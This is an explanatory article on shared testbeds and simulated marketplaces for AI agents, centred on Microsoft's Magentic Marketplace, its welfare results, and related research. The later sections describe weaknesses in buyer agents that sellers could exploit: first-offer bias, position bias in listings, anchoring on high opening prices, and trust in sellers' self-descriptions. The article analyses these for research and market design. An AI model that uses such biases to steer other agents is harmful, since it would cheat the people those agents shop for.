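# Shared sandboxes and simulated marketplaces for testing how AI agents from different developers interact

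## What shared testbeds for agents from different developers are

A shared testbed is an environment in which AI agents interact while researchers record what they do. The agents may run on models from different companies or be written by different people. Recent examples include simulated marketplaces, a second-hand market among colleagues, programming contests, rival vending businesses and small artificial societies. Interest in them has grown because software has begun to search, negotiate and pay on its users' behalf, and the other party to a deal may soon be software too.

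A woman who needs a washing machine by Friday and will pay at most £450 might give the task to an agent, which is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, such as sending messages or payments, over many steps. She is the agent's principal, the person or business it acts for. The shop is the principal of a second agent. The two agents exchange messages about models, delivery and price until they agree on a deal or give up. The program around each language model, called a scaffold, supplies its instructions ("do not go above £450"), its tools (a product search, a way to pay) and its memory of earlier messages. Two agents that run on the same language model can bargain quite differently because their scaffolds give them different instructions and information.

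*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents and businesses' agents start with incomplete information. The customer's agent does not know which businesses can meet the request or at what price, and the business's agent does not know the customer's budget or tastes, so they have to find out by talking.

### Why testing each agent alone leaves questions open

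The shop could test its agent privately on a few hundred invented enquiries, but that would only show how the agent handles those enquiries. Once in use, the agent will meet customers' agents, which the shop did not build and cannot inspect. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal condition of long-running deployments, in which an operator's agents work alongside others whose behaviour and origin the operator may be unable to control. An agent that does well with one set of partners can also fail with another. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is because one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment.

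Some outcomes are also produced by the group of agents rather than by any one of them. An example that predates language models is the first Trading Agent Competition, held in July 2000, in which eight bidding programs competed in each game. Each program played a travel agent with eight clients and bought flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets for them at auction. Hotel rooms were scarce, and every winning bidder paid the price of the lowest winning bid. *Multiagent Competitions and Research* (Stone, 2003) shows that under the 2001 rules, if 16 rooms drew fifteen bids of $300 and two of $150, all 16 would sell for $150. A program could therefore bid far more than it expected to pay, as long as few others did the same.

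*Autonomous Bidding Agents in the Trading Agent Competition* (Greenwald and Stone, 2001) reports that a few programs in the preliminary rounds bid about $1,000 for hotel rooms. They always got the rooms, paid far less than their bids and generally beat the field. Other teams noticed, and according to Stone, the share of programs bidding high rose from 14% in the qualifying round to 58% by the finals. There were then often more high bids than rooms, so the lowest winning bid was also high, and many programs finished with negative scores. A developer who had tested high bidding against the qualifying field would have correctly found that it worked, but that result no longer held once many other programs were bidding high too.

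### Where the method comes from

The best-known predecessor of these testbeds is a tournament of very simple programs. For *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) asked experts, mostly game theorists, for programs to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 points and the other earned none. Each of the 14 programs played a 200-round game against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, scored the most points. It also won a second tournament of 63 programs, whose designers had seen the results of the first.

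Many readers took this as general advice on how to behave. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalyzed the scores of the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* and found the victory fragile. They split the programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 combinations. Tit-for-tat won 11.0% of these tournaments, against 30.0% for the original runner-up. When the programs were ranked by matches won instead of points, tit-for-tat came last, because it can never outscore the program it is playing. The original order among the eight programs that never defected first depended largely on how they scored against two of the lower-ranked entries. Rankings on any leaderboard where agents play each other likewise depend on which agents take part and how they are scored.

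The Trading Agent Competition applied the idea to markets. Ketter and Symeonidis (2012), in *Competitive Benchmarking*, explain that researchers wanted an artificial market because real trading environments are proprietary, so nobody can compare methods in them openly. The first contest drew 16 programs from six countries, and the series had attracted more than 350 entries by 2012. Later games covered supply chains, advertising auctions and electricity. Research teams wrote their own programs, and after each contest the organisers encouraged them to release the code so that others could run experiments with it. Researchers found a design flaw in the purchasing side of the supply-chain game, and only teams with strong programmers could take part, which kept many economists out.

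Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues built at DeepMind, is a standard test of how well AI players cope with strangers. The players are neural networks that learn by trial and error in small game worlds. In one of these, players pick apples, and a patch that they strip bare never grows back. A developer trains a population in such a world, and the researchers then mix in players that the population has never met. The newcomers are a minority in some tests, while in others they are the majority and the trained players have to fit in with their habits. A third kind of test fills the world with copies of one player to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way. A carmaker faces all of these conditions, because its self-driving cars may be a small share of traffic one year and most of it a few years later. Surprisingly, training players to maximise the group's total reward often made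 them worse at coping with strangers than training each to maximise its own.

Those players could not talk. Stanford's Smallville, which Park and colleagues presented in 2023, used language models to run its characters. As Akkil and colleagues describe it, each character recorded its experiences, scored them for importance and periodically drew reflections from them, which produced social behaviour that looked believably human. Smallville ran for one to seven simulated days in a closed world, on a single model. Project Sid, a later and larger simulation inside the video game Minecraft, also used one vendor's models, so neither could show how different companies' models interact.

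### Two meanings of "many developers"

Most of today's testbeds run different companies' models in one scaffold written by the testbed's operator. In Emergence World, for example, every agent uses the same catalogue of tools and the same three memory systems, whichever company's model does the reasoning. Vending-Bench Arena, where models run competing shops, also puts them in a shared scaffold. The Trading Agent Competition instead brought together whole agents from different authors, who each decided how their program should reason, what it should remember and what it should try to achieve.

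The top four programs of 2000 show how much freedom that leaves. Each had to divide the goods it had bought among its clients. Greenwald and Stone report that ATTac, using integer programming, and RoxyBot, using a tree search, found the best possible allocation in all 13 of their games. UmbcTac allocated goods to one client at a time and found the best allocation in 7 of 13. ATTac also predicted hotel prices from earlier games, which helped it pull ahead once prices rose sharply.

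The difference affects what an experiment can establish. When all agents share a scaffold and a researcher sees behaviour change after swapping the model, there is good reason to attribute the change to the model. But a shared scaffold also removes much of the variety that makes real markets hard. Any gap in its instructions is shared by every agent. No agent receives an offer in a format it was not built for, and none has instructions that a rival wrote to exploit the others. Using whole agents from different developers restores this variety but makes results harder to explain, because the winner may have benefited from a better model, a better prompt or a convenient set of opponents. Developers also change their agents in response to one another, as the travel programs' developers did. This is realistic, but a contest can encourage tricks that only work in the game. Stone lists this as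 a hazard of competitions, along with an obsession with winning that leads teams to keep successful methods secret.

A testbed can be open to agents from outside developers even if none have supplied any. Bansal and colleagues designed a protocol that specifies only how agents communicate with the market, so agents that follow hard-coded rules can trade alongside agents that run on language models. But their experiments used agents that the Microsoft team set up.

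### The design choices

Testbeds also differ in whether the goods are real, which affects what researchers can learn from the results. Bansal and colleagues invented their customers and businesses, so they can repeat an experiment exactly and compare what buyers got with the best they could have got. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents traded employees' real belongings. The people who received the goods can say whether the deal was any good, but the researchers have no list of what each item was truly worth to each person.

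Testbed designers also choose between a closed environment and the live internet. Emergence World feeds its agents current New York weather, news and web pages. Akkil and colleagues value this because the agents then respond to events that no experimenter scripted, and they accept that nobody can cleanly trace long-run behaviour to one cause inside the simulation. Operators can switch off the live feeds when they want identical conditions.

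Testbeds also differ in their population, which is single-model if all agents run on the same model and mixed if they run on different ones. A mixed population comes closer to an open ecosystem, where agents of independent operators meet and no one party controls them all. However, a researcher needs to test both kinds of population under the same rules to learn what effect the mixing itself has.

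A testbed can give agents a fixed task or an open goal. If an agent is told to buy a particular meal at the lowest price, anyone can check how well it did. Open goals, like those in AI Village, allow behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but observers can disagree about what they saw.

Finally, researchers can run the same situation many times or let one history continue for days or weeks. Many runs let them estimate how often a behaviour occurs. A single history can show only that a behaviour is possible, but it gives slow developments such as alliances and drifting habits time to appear. The Emergence World study ran for 15 days of real time, with one world for each condition. These choices constrain one another, since an experiment that combines real goods, live news and a long history can hardly be repeated exactly.

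### The argument for open markets

Much of the work on agent marketplaces starts from an economic argument. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) starts with the effort it takes to explain one's needs to a new business. For example, a person who might like a cheaper tax preparer stays with her current one because she would have to explain her finances again. If her assistant agent could explain them to a service agent at each business, switching would take her almost no effort and businesses would have to compete harder for her. When the paper appeared, few commercial agents could do this. A retailer's chatbot served only people who came to that retailer, while general-purpose agents clicked through websites made for humans and could request only what the web forms offered.

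The argument then depends on the difference between unscripted and unrestricted communication. Unscripted communication, in which two agents can discuss anything without a format agreed in advance, depends on technology. Whether communication is also unrestricted, so that any agent may approach any other, depends on who owns the market. A firm with many users could give away capable assistants but let them deal only with service agents on its own platform, much as an app store admits only approved apps. Rothschild and colleagues call such platforms "agentic walled gardens" and contrast them with an open "web of agents", where any agent can join and trade.

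Their case for openness is about market power. Platforms such as Amazon and Expedia match buyers with sellers, charge referral fees and set the rankings. Agents that can find each other without a platform weaken that position. Some intermediaries would survive because people still want dispute resolution or travel insurance, but they would make less profit because customers could leave easily. In a walled garden, the owner keeps its market power and can probably sell places in the ranking as platforms now sell advertising. Rothschild and colleagues grant that closed platforms can screen out fraudulent agents, make good ones easier to find and insure users against an agent's mistakes. An open web needs companies and governments to agree on standards, as well as working ways to establish trust and security between strangers. The paper contains no formal model and no data, so it doesn't show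 how large the gains from openness would be or whether fraud would cancel them out.

Microsoft has been less even-handed in public. Its *Opening digital markets so AI can shop — and negotiate — for you* presents the open version as the most beneficial path and quotes Rothschild as saying that walled gardens would mean "less overall welfare and opportunity for society", though he acknowledges a trade-off with safety and control. Microsoft has a stake in the question, and the paper names Microsoft Copilot among the assistants well placed to become a walled garden.

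*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) argues that earlier open systems failed for financial reasons. The Semantic Web, a 2000s project to make web data readable by machines, had no revenue to maintain its shared vocabularies, and the agent standards of the same era had no link to payment systems. On this view, open ecosystems that cannot pay their participants either collapse or become closed platforms. The gap may be narrowing. Bansal and colleagues point to a payment protocol for agents that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

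*The Agentic Economy* has ten authors, eight of whom also worked on the Magentic Marketplace. The marketplace rules out walled gardens by letting any agent find and contact any other, but one central server, controlled by the experimenters, handles every search, message and payment.

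## Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace: how it works and how well buyers did

Microsoft's researchers described the Magentic Marketplace in October 2025 and released its code for others to use. They wanted to know how close a customer's agent could come to the best available deal.

### One purchase, step by step

Bansal and colleagues print sample data that describe each customer and restaurant in a few lines of a file. One customer, Alice Babel, wants a Crispy Flautas Plate from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

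Each restaurant's agent first registers with the server, giving its name and a short description of the business. The server returns a token, which the agent attaches to its later requests as a kind of password. Alice's agent also registers, then asks the server which actions the market permits. The server replies with a list of them and the format each one requires.

Next, Alice's agent writes a search query. The server returns the names and descriptions of matching restaurants but leaves out most of what Alice needs to know. For example, the description of one sample restaurant, Casa Sabor Mexicano, advertises creative cocktails and a lively space but doesn't mention that it has no parking. A customer's agent has to ask the restaurant's agent, which has that information and the menu prices.

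Alice's agent sends text messages to whichever restaurants it chooses. According to *Agents*, a page of Microsoft's documentation for the software, a business's agent checks for new messages, answers any it finds, and otherwise waits a moment before checking again. It can reply with text or with an order proposal, a structured offer that lists items, quantities and prices. Alice's agent collects its messages and decides whether to accept the proposal. To accept, it sends a payment that includes the proposal's identification number. In the example in Microsoft's *Marketplace Protocol*, the restaurant's agent then confirms the payment and the conversation ends.

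Only customers' agents can search and pay, and only businesses' agents can propose orders, so a restaurant with empty tables can't approach a customer first. Bansal and colleagues chose this arrangement because customers usually start the search in today's markets, but suggest that later versions could let businesses look for customers.

### Three endpoints and five actions

The marketplace has only three endpoints, which are server addresses where agents can send requests. Agents use the first to register, the second to ask which actions exist and the third to carry out any of the five actions: searching, sending a text message, sending an order proposal, sending a payment and receiving messages.

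When an agent joins Magentic Marketplace, it asks the server for a list of available actions. Models discover tools in much the same way through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to software tools. If a researcher adds refunds to the marketplace, a refund action appears in the list, and newer agents can use it while older ones work as before. A market with many functions would normally need many endpoints, and adding or changing one could break existing agents. The marketplace runs on HTTP, the standard web protocol, which Amazon, eBay and Shopify also use.

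The server receives only an agent's requests, so it can accept rule-based agents alongside language models. But the protocol doesn't standardise the conversation between agents. A rule-based restaurant agent could send a valid order proposal and still fail to understand "is there somewhere to sit outside?" The published experiments provide little evidence about this problem because Microsoft supplied the agents on both sides.

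### The invented customers and what they gain

Bansal and colleagues generated two kinds of market, one with Mexican restaurants and one with building contractors. They began with a list of items, each with an average price and a spread around it. Every customer received one to three items to buy and one or two required amenities, which for contractors meant attributes such as a background-checked crew or multilingual staff. A language model turned each set of requirements into an ordinary written request.

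The researchers then built several businesses around each customer. They put the customer's items on each menu along with other items, drew the prices independently, and gave only some of the businesses the right amenities. They also made sure that no customer's order was contained in another's, so an offer tailored to one person would not satisfy someone else. The small market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

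Each purchase receives a score:

utility = value × fit − price

Value is what a fully met request is worth to the customer in dollars, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice the average price of the items. Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every required item and amenity, and 0 if anything is missing. If Alice's items cost $20 on average, a complete order is worth $40 to her, and a complete offer at $18 gives her $40 − $18 = $22. If she pays $15 at a restaurant that lacks live music, the fit is 0 and she ends up with −$15, which is worse than buying nothing.

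This all-or-nothing rule makes fit far more important than price. A better price might save Alice a few dollars, while a missing amenity costs her the full $40 of value. Suppose her agent pays the average price without asking about amenities. She gains $20 if the restaurant fits and loses $20 if it doesn't, so the agent has to be right more than half the time to do better than not buying. Many real customers would accept a good meal without a band, but the formula gives that meal no value.

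Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases. It leaves out the businesses, so a $1 discount raises it by $1 even though the restaurant receives $1 less. For this reason, *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), which examines how researchers evaluate simulated markets of this kind, recommends a complete account of welfare. In its case study, protective market rules created value only when sellers had a particular way of destroying it. Otherwise, the rules could transfer money between buyers and sellers or reduce total value.

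The agents' loyalties are also simpler than they might be in practice. Alice's agent has instructions to maximise her utility and is told the average price of her order. As Bansal and colleagues point out, any welfare it loses comes from its mistakes, because it has no interests that conflict with hers. A commercial assistant might have conflicting interests if its owner earned referral fees from restaurants.

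### How the agents compared with simple rules

To interpret the welfare totals, Bansal and colleagues calculated what four simple shoppers would have achieved without any conversation. Suppose three restaurants have everything on Alice's order. The first charges $15 but lacks the live music she wants. The second charges $18 and the third $23, and both have all the amenities she wants.

| Shopper | What the shopper knows | How the shopper chooses | Alice's gain |
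|---|---|---|---|
| Random, items only | Menus | At random among all three | $8 on average |
| Cheapest | Menus and prices | The $15 restaurant | −$15 |
| Random, items and amenities | Menus and amenities | At random between the two that fit | $19.50 on average |
| Optimal | Everything | The $18 restaurant | $22 |

The cheapest restaurant is a bad choice in this example, though choosing the cheapest would sometimes work well for other customers. Bansal and colleagues consider random choice by menu alone the weakest of the four rules.

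They then tested the agents with two kinds of search. With lexical search, which matches a query's words against menus, an agent had to write the query, look through pages of ten results and decide which businesses to contact. With perfect search, the server gave it the three businesses that best matched the request. In both cases the agent had to ask about details and choose a business, so the difference between the two scores shows how much welfare was lost because agents had to find the right businesses themselves. Each experiment ran five times.

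With lexical search, all six proprietary models beat both choosing at random among businesses with matching menus and choosing the cheapest. The six were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The baseline shopper that knew every business's amenities was harder to beat. This makes sense given the formula, since an agent that asks about live music before paying avoids the mistake that loses the most value.

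Perfect search raised the scores further. The paper names GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as coming very close to the optimum and beating the shopper who knew amenities but not prices. In Microsoft's announcement, Bansal and colleagues instead list Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 as nearly reaching the optimum. Only GPT-4.1 is on both lists. Both accounts present these totals in charts without exact figures, which gives little basis for ranking the best models.

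The results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were more mixed. OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20b beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market under both kinds of search. Qwen3-4B, a still smaller model from Alibaba, came close to GPT-4o in the contractor market. Both did noticeably worse when they had to search for themselves. Qwen3-14B, an older but larger model, did badly throughout. The researchers read seven of its trials and found that it sometimes stopped before paying, criticised its own wrong action while carrying it out, or bought far too much without any apparent criteria.

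The experiments give reasonable evidence that good 2025 models could ask strangers for missing information and act sensibly on the answers. They are weaker evidence that markets with agents on both sides are better than the alternatives, because Bansal and colleagues did not compare them with human shoppers or with agents that read ordinary websites. The optimal shopper also has a very simple task, which is to remove every business that fails a requirement and pick the cheapest of the rest. If all the restaurants published their menus, prices and amenities in a standard format, a basic database query would do this perfectly. Conversation helped here because the businesses had not published those facts. Rothschild and colleagues' economic argument is about needs too complicated to put in a listing, such as a person's tax affairs, and none of the invented customers has a need like that.

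### Why more search results made things worse

Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, using lexical search in the larger restaurant market. Consumer welfare fell for every model they tried, even though an agent can read a hundred results in seconds, which few people would bother to do.

The dollar totals below are approximate and come from Microsoft's announcement. The best possible total was about $2,200, or $22 for each of the 100 customers.

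| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | about 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | about 21% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | $2,000 | $1,100 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | 65.4% |

The paper gives exact percentages for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, and the other two are calculated from the rounded totals. The announcement gives two figures for GPT-5, $1,400 in the text and about $1,100 in the chart, but only the lower one fits the paper's 44%. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this experiment, so it might have done better with more.

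Most of the models made little use of the longer lists. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o sent roughly five to ten messages per customer however many results they received, and Sonnet 4 sent ten to fifteen. GPT-5's message count rose to about 40 and then levelled off. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash kept contacting more businesses as the list grew, going from about five messages to more than 110.

To explain the fall in welfare, the paper suggests that some models, such as GPT-4.1, are good at guessing which businesses on a long list are worth contacting, while others get confused and choose badly. Sonnet 4, for instance, often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. In a later talk, Bansal attributed the fall to agents exploring too little, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini contacted far more businesses and still did worse.

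The researchers hypothesize that contacting unsuitable businesses then does harm in two ways. The replies would fill up the text that the agent has to keep track of. They would also make the first offers to arrive more likely to be poor ones, and the agents had a strong tendency to accept the first offer. The researchers say the effect may come from their own design choices combined with the weaknesses of current agents, and may not be a general feature of agent markets.

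The market's design supports that caution. Three businesses were generated around each customer, so a good list of three results contains most of the businesses likely to satisfy her. GPT-5's score of about $2,000 with only three results suggests that the search usually found suitable businesses. If so, the other 97 results on a list of 100 would mostly be businesses built around other customers' orders. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether an agent can ignore irrelevant results, but a poor test of whether wider choice helps, since that would require a market where the fortieth result might be the best deal.

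Even so, the effect is large enough to matter to anyone who runs such a market. The number of search results is a setting, and Microsoft's *run* reference page gives its default as ten. By raising it from 3 to 100, an operator could have cut what Sonnet 4 earned for the average customer from about $18 to about $6 without changing the agent.

### Which models met which

Bansal and colleagues report each welfare result under the name of one model, but they never say which model ran the businesses. The documentation suggests that customers and businesses used the same one. Microsoft's *Getting Started* tells users to choose a model in a single settings file, and the common options for running an experiment don't include separate models for customers and businesses. *Experiment Orchestration*, a machine-generated third-party guide to the code, shows the program creating business agents without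 naming a model for them, though the code it shows is abridged. The software may have other options, however, and the researchers may have used a different setup for the paper.

If customers and businesses did share a model, each welfare total reflects how well that model both buys and sells. Sonnet 4's total would then depend on how well it shopped for 100 customers and how clearly it answered questions for 300 restaurants. Qwen3-14B's very poor results might come partly from restaurants that never sent a usable offer. The totals would still measure how well a market run entirely on one model performs, but they would not show which model a customer should choose for her own agent.

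The other possibility is that one fixed model ran all the businesses. This would make the comparison between shoppers fairer, because they would all have faced the same kind of seller. The ranking might still change with a different seller, such as one that gave vaguer answers or bargained harder.

The reported results don't show what happens when models from several companies trade in the same market. Mixing models could make results worse if agents misunderstand one another's messages, or if a stronger seller takes advantage of a weaker buyer. It could also help, because customers' agents that run on different models may not all make the same mistake. Researchers could test this with the existing software protocol. The study's nine models allow 81 pairings of a customer model with a business model, and 72 of these combine different models. Comparing those 72 with the nine same-model markets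 would show how much the pairing matters. A further experiment could mix models within each side.

Such an experiment would also need to check that the sellers behave like real sellers. *When Guardrails Look Effective* warns that a simulated market can produce precise-looking prices and welfare totals even when its sellers do not. In the paper's case study, changing the sellers' incentives did not move profits consistently in one direction, and a strong result in favour of protective rules turned out to depend largely on the scaffold. The study did not repeat Microsoft's experiments, but Bansal and colleagues report no similar check on whether their business agents responded to an incentive to earn more.

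All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. Bansal's talk at the Microsoft Research Forum presented the same findings and covered no newer models. The experiments also leave out learning from one purchase to the next, so a customer whose agent has paid for a meal without the promised music can't warn others or avoid that restaurant next time. The researchers suggest adding repeated trade, reviews and human participants. Reviews, at least, should be fairly easy to add because of how the action endpoint is designed.

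## First-offer bias and manipulation in the Magentic Marketplace

Bansal and colleagues found that longer search lists left customers worse off, and they attributed this partly to their agents' habit of accepting the first offer. They measured this habit in a separate experiment. They also tested two other weaknesses that a seller could exploit: a preference for certain positions in the search results and a readiness to trust whatever a business writes about itself.

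### Order in the list and order of arrival

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list. To test for it, Bansal and colleagues gave customers' agents three identical businesses and changed only their order in the search results. An unbiased agent would choose each position about a third of the time, and GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that. Qwen3-4B chose the third-listed business 57.1% of the time among restaurants and 66.7% among contractors. The researchers describe this as more than double the rate expected by chance, though 66.7% is exactly double and 57.1% is about 1.7 times.

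The other test looked at first-offer bias, a buyer agent's tendency to accept the first offer to arrive, which Microsoft's paper calls "first-proposal bias". The researchers recorded whether each agent accepted the first, second or third offer it received. In Microsoft's announcement, Bansal and colleagues give these rates:

| Model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
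| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3-14B made too few payments to show a preference. The paper reports that the other models chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time across the two markets, and it describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The smallest advantage was well below that range, at 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 choosing among contractors. It took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. In the table, the three models that ever chose a third offer chose the first 12 to 14 times as often. GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B never chose a third offer, so no ratio can be calculated for them.

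These ratios are probably based on very few choices. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made about 15 choices. If so, Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer 14 times and the third once, and one different choice would have lowered its ratio from 14 to 6.5. The preference is much more certain than its size. An agent choosing at random among three offers would take the first at least 14 times in about two of every million sets of 15 choices. GPT-4.1's 60% would be nine out of 15, and a random agent would take the first offer at least that often about 3% of the time.

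### Did taking the first offer cost the buyer anything?

Bansal and colleagues state that the three businesses were identical in the list test, but they don't say whether the competing offers were identical in the arrival test. If the offers were identical, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first one. No better offer ever arrived in that case, so the paper's warning that better offers lose if they arrive late would be an inference from the agents' habits. If the offers differed, some customers may have overpaid, but the researchers don't report by how much.

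Suppose three restaurants send Alice's agent valid offers of $18, $20 and $22 for the same meal, in random order. If the agent always takes the first offer, she pays $20 on average. If it waits for all three and takes the cheapest, she pays $18. If it waits for only two, she pays $18.67 on average, which is most of the saving. If the meal is worth $40 to her, taking the first offer reduces her average gain from $22 to $20. She would lose far more if the first offer came from a restaurant without the live music she asked for.

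The marketplace's welfare results suggest that the agents were not simply paying whoever answered first. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the baseline shopper, which chose at random among suitable businesses. An agent that always accepted the first offer would do no better than that shopper unless cheaper businesses also happened to answer sooner, so these agents must have compared prices at some stage. They might have asked several restaurants about prices by text message, picked one, and only then received a formal offer from it. The first offer would then often be the one they already wanted, and a high first-offer rate would be weak evidence of how carefully they had shopped.

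The cause of this bias is also uncertain. Because it appeared in both proprietary and open-weight models, Bansal and colleagues suspect a limitation in how language models handle decisions that unfold over time. But they ran all of these models in their own baseline agents, so the cause could equally be the scaffold. If a scaffold shows the model one new offer and prompts it for its next action, paying is an obvious next step. Running the same model in two scaffolds, one of which blocks payment until several offers have arrived, would help separate these explanations.

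First-offer bias may have hidden some position bias. Suppose an agent wrote to all three identical restaurants and paid whichever replied first. If their reply times varied at random, its choices would be spread evenly across the three list positions, however much attention it gave the top one. This could also explain the even spread that Bansal and colleagues take as a sign that the better models can consider a list's entries together.

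### Position bias in a mock shop

A larger study, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), found strong position bias in two of the same models. The researchers built a mock online shop and had AI agents buy everyday products from it, such as toothpaste and toilet paper. Only the buyers were agents, so they had no sellers to question or bargain with. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly attached labels such as "sponsored". They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed a product's chance of being chosen. Because they had assigned the features at random, they could treat the estimates as causal effects.

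A product's position on the page had a large effect on how often models chose it, and the effect differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner. Moving it to the second or third column of the top row made Sonnet choose it about five times as often, while moving it to the top left corner gave only half that increase. A seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 buying it less often. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by only about 17%.

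The results are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that GPT-4.1 showed almost no position bias. One likely reason is sample size. Allouah and colleagues analysed between 3,756 and 3,953 choices per model, whereas a test of about 15 choices could easily miss a moderate bias. The tasks also differ. An agent in the mock shop picks directly from the page, while one in the marketplace first writes to businesses, and its decision depends on their replies. Page format is a less likely reason, because the advantage of a high position remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain text list much like the one a marketplace agent receives. In that test, Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry and Gemini the third.

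Later work has found order effects in newer models too. A poster on an updated version of the mock-shop study, by the same team (listed there as Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues), names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and again finds that position effects differ between models. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures marketing cues by the price premium they can offset, and reports a strong primacy bias, a preference for whatever comes first. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, cites Microsoft's first-offer result. It requires a model to pass a check for order effects before drawing any conclusion about the model's preferences, because if an agent chooses by order, its choices don't show whether it cares more about price or quality. These studies use their own shops and booking tasks, so they can't show how large Microsoft's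 first-offer effect would be with 2026 models.

### How an opening price affects the deal

Bansal and colleagues describe the agents as "anchoring" on the first offer. In psychology, anchoring means that the first number people hear pulls their later judgements towards it. Anchoring differs from accepting the first offer, because an agent that pays immediately makes no later judgement for the number to affect. But the two effects could combine if an agent prefers the first restaurant that answers and also lets that restaurant's opening price shape what it thinks is fair.

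In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested anchoring by having pairs of agents haggle over 161 second-hand items. In some negotiations they told the seller to open above its target price, and in others they also warned the buyer about this tactic. They ran each condition 322 times per model and scored buyers on a scale where 1 means paying the target price and 0 means paying the highest acceptable price. They used the highest acceptable price only for scoring and never told the agents what it was.

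GPT-4o buyers scored −0.04 on average without special instructions, −0.41 when the seller opened high, and −0.35 when they also had a warning. For one item, a stool that the seller hoped to sell for $15 and the buyer hoped to get for $13, these averages correspond to prices of about $14.46, $14.97 and $14.89. The high opening therefore raised the price by about 51 cents, and the warning lowered it by about 8. Llama 3 buyers lost more to the high opening, falling from 0.42 to −0.21, but they also recovered more with the warning, which brought them to −0.02. Takenami and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, were less affected.

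Anchoring persists in later models. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that opening proposals strongly predicted final prices when frontier models bargained with copies of themselves. The size of the effect depends on who makes the first offer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared 1,080 supply-chain negotiations opened by the buyer with 1,080 opened by the seller. Opening payment terms were strongly correlated with final terms when buyers went first, and much less so when sellers did. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), where many agents traded in one market, the first offer also influenced agents on the other side, who had not yet made an offer and were free to ignore it.

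The marketplace's rules let only businesses send formal offers, though customers' agents can mention a price in a text message. This matters because *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that higher opening prices generally led to higher deal prices, and that buyers paid less on average when they named the first price. Letting customers' agents send formal bids too would be a small change to the software, and researchers could then test whether it lowers what customers pay.

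### How the habit rewards speed, and what could be done

If customers' agents take the first acceptable offer when better ones are on the way, businesses have little reason to improve their offers. Suppose three equally fast restaurants charge $20 for the same meal and share 300 customers equally. If one cuts its price to $18, its 100 customers bring in $1,800 instead of $2,000, and it wins no new ones because the other customers' agents accept an offer before they see the lower price. The cut would have won all 300 customers if the agents had compared offers. As it is, the restaurant could win them all by spending the $200 on answering a second faster instead.

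The fastest restaurant could also charge more, up to the most the agents will pay. To stay fastest, it might choose a small, quick language model over a more thorough one, or send an offer before checking that it can meet the whole request. Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race over response time, but one can't develop in their marketplace because its businesses don't adapt between purchases.

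One remedy is to collect offers for a fixed time and then show them all together. If the market held every offer for 30 seconds, a restaurant that replied in one second would have no advantage over one that needed 20. Customers would have to wait half a minute, which hardly matters for dinner but might for a taxi. A business where a person approves each offer could also miss the deadline. The offers would still have to appear in some order, so an agent with the position bias that Allouah and colleagues measured might favour the top of the page. Shuffling the offers would be fairer to the restaurants, since each would be at the top equally often, but Alice could still miss the $18 offer whenever it appeared in a position her agent tends to overlook.

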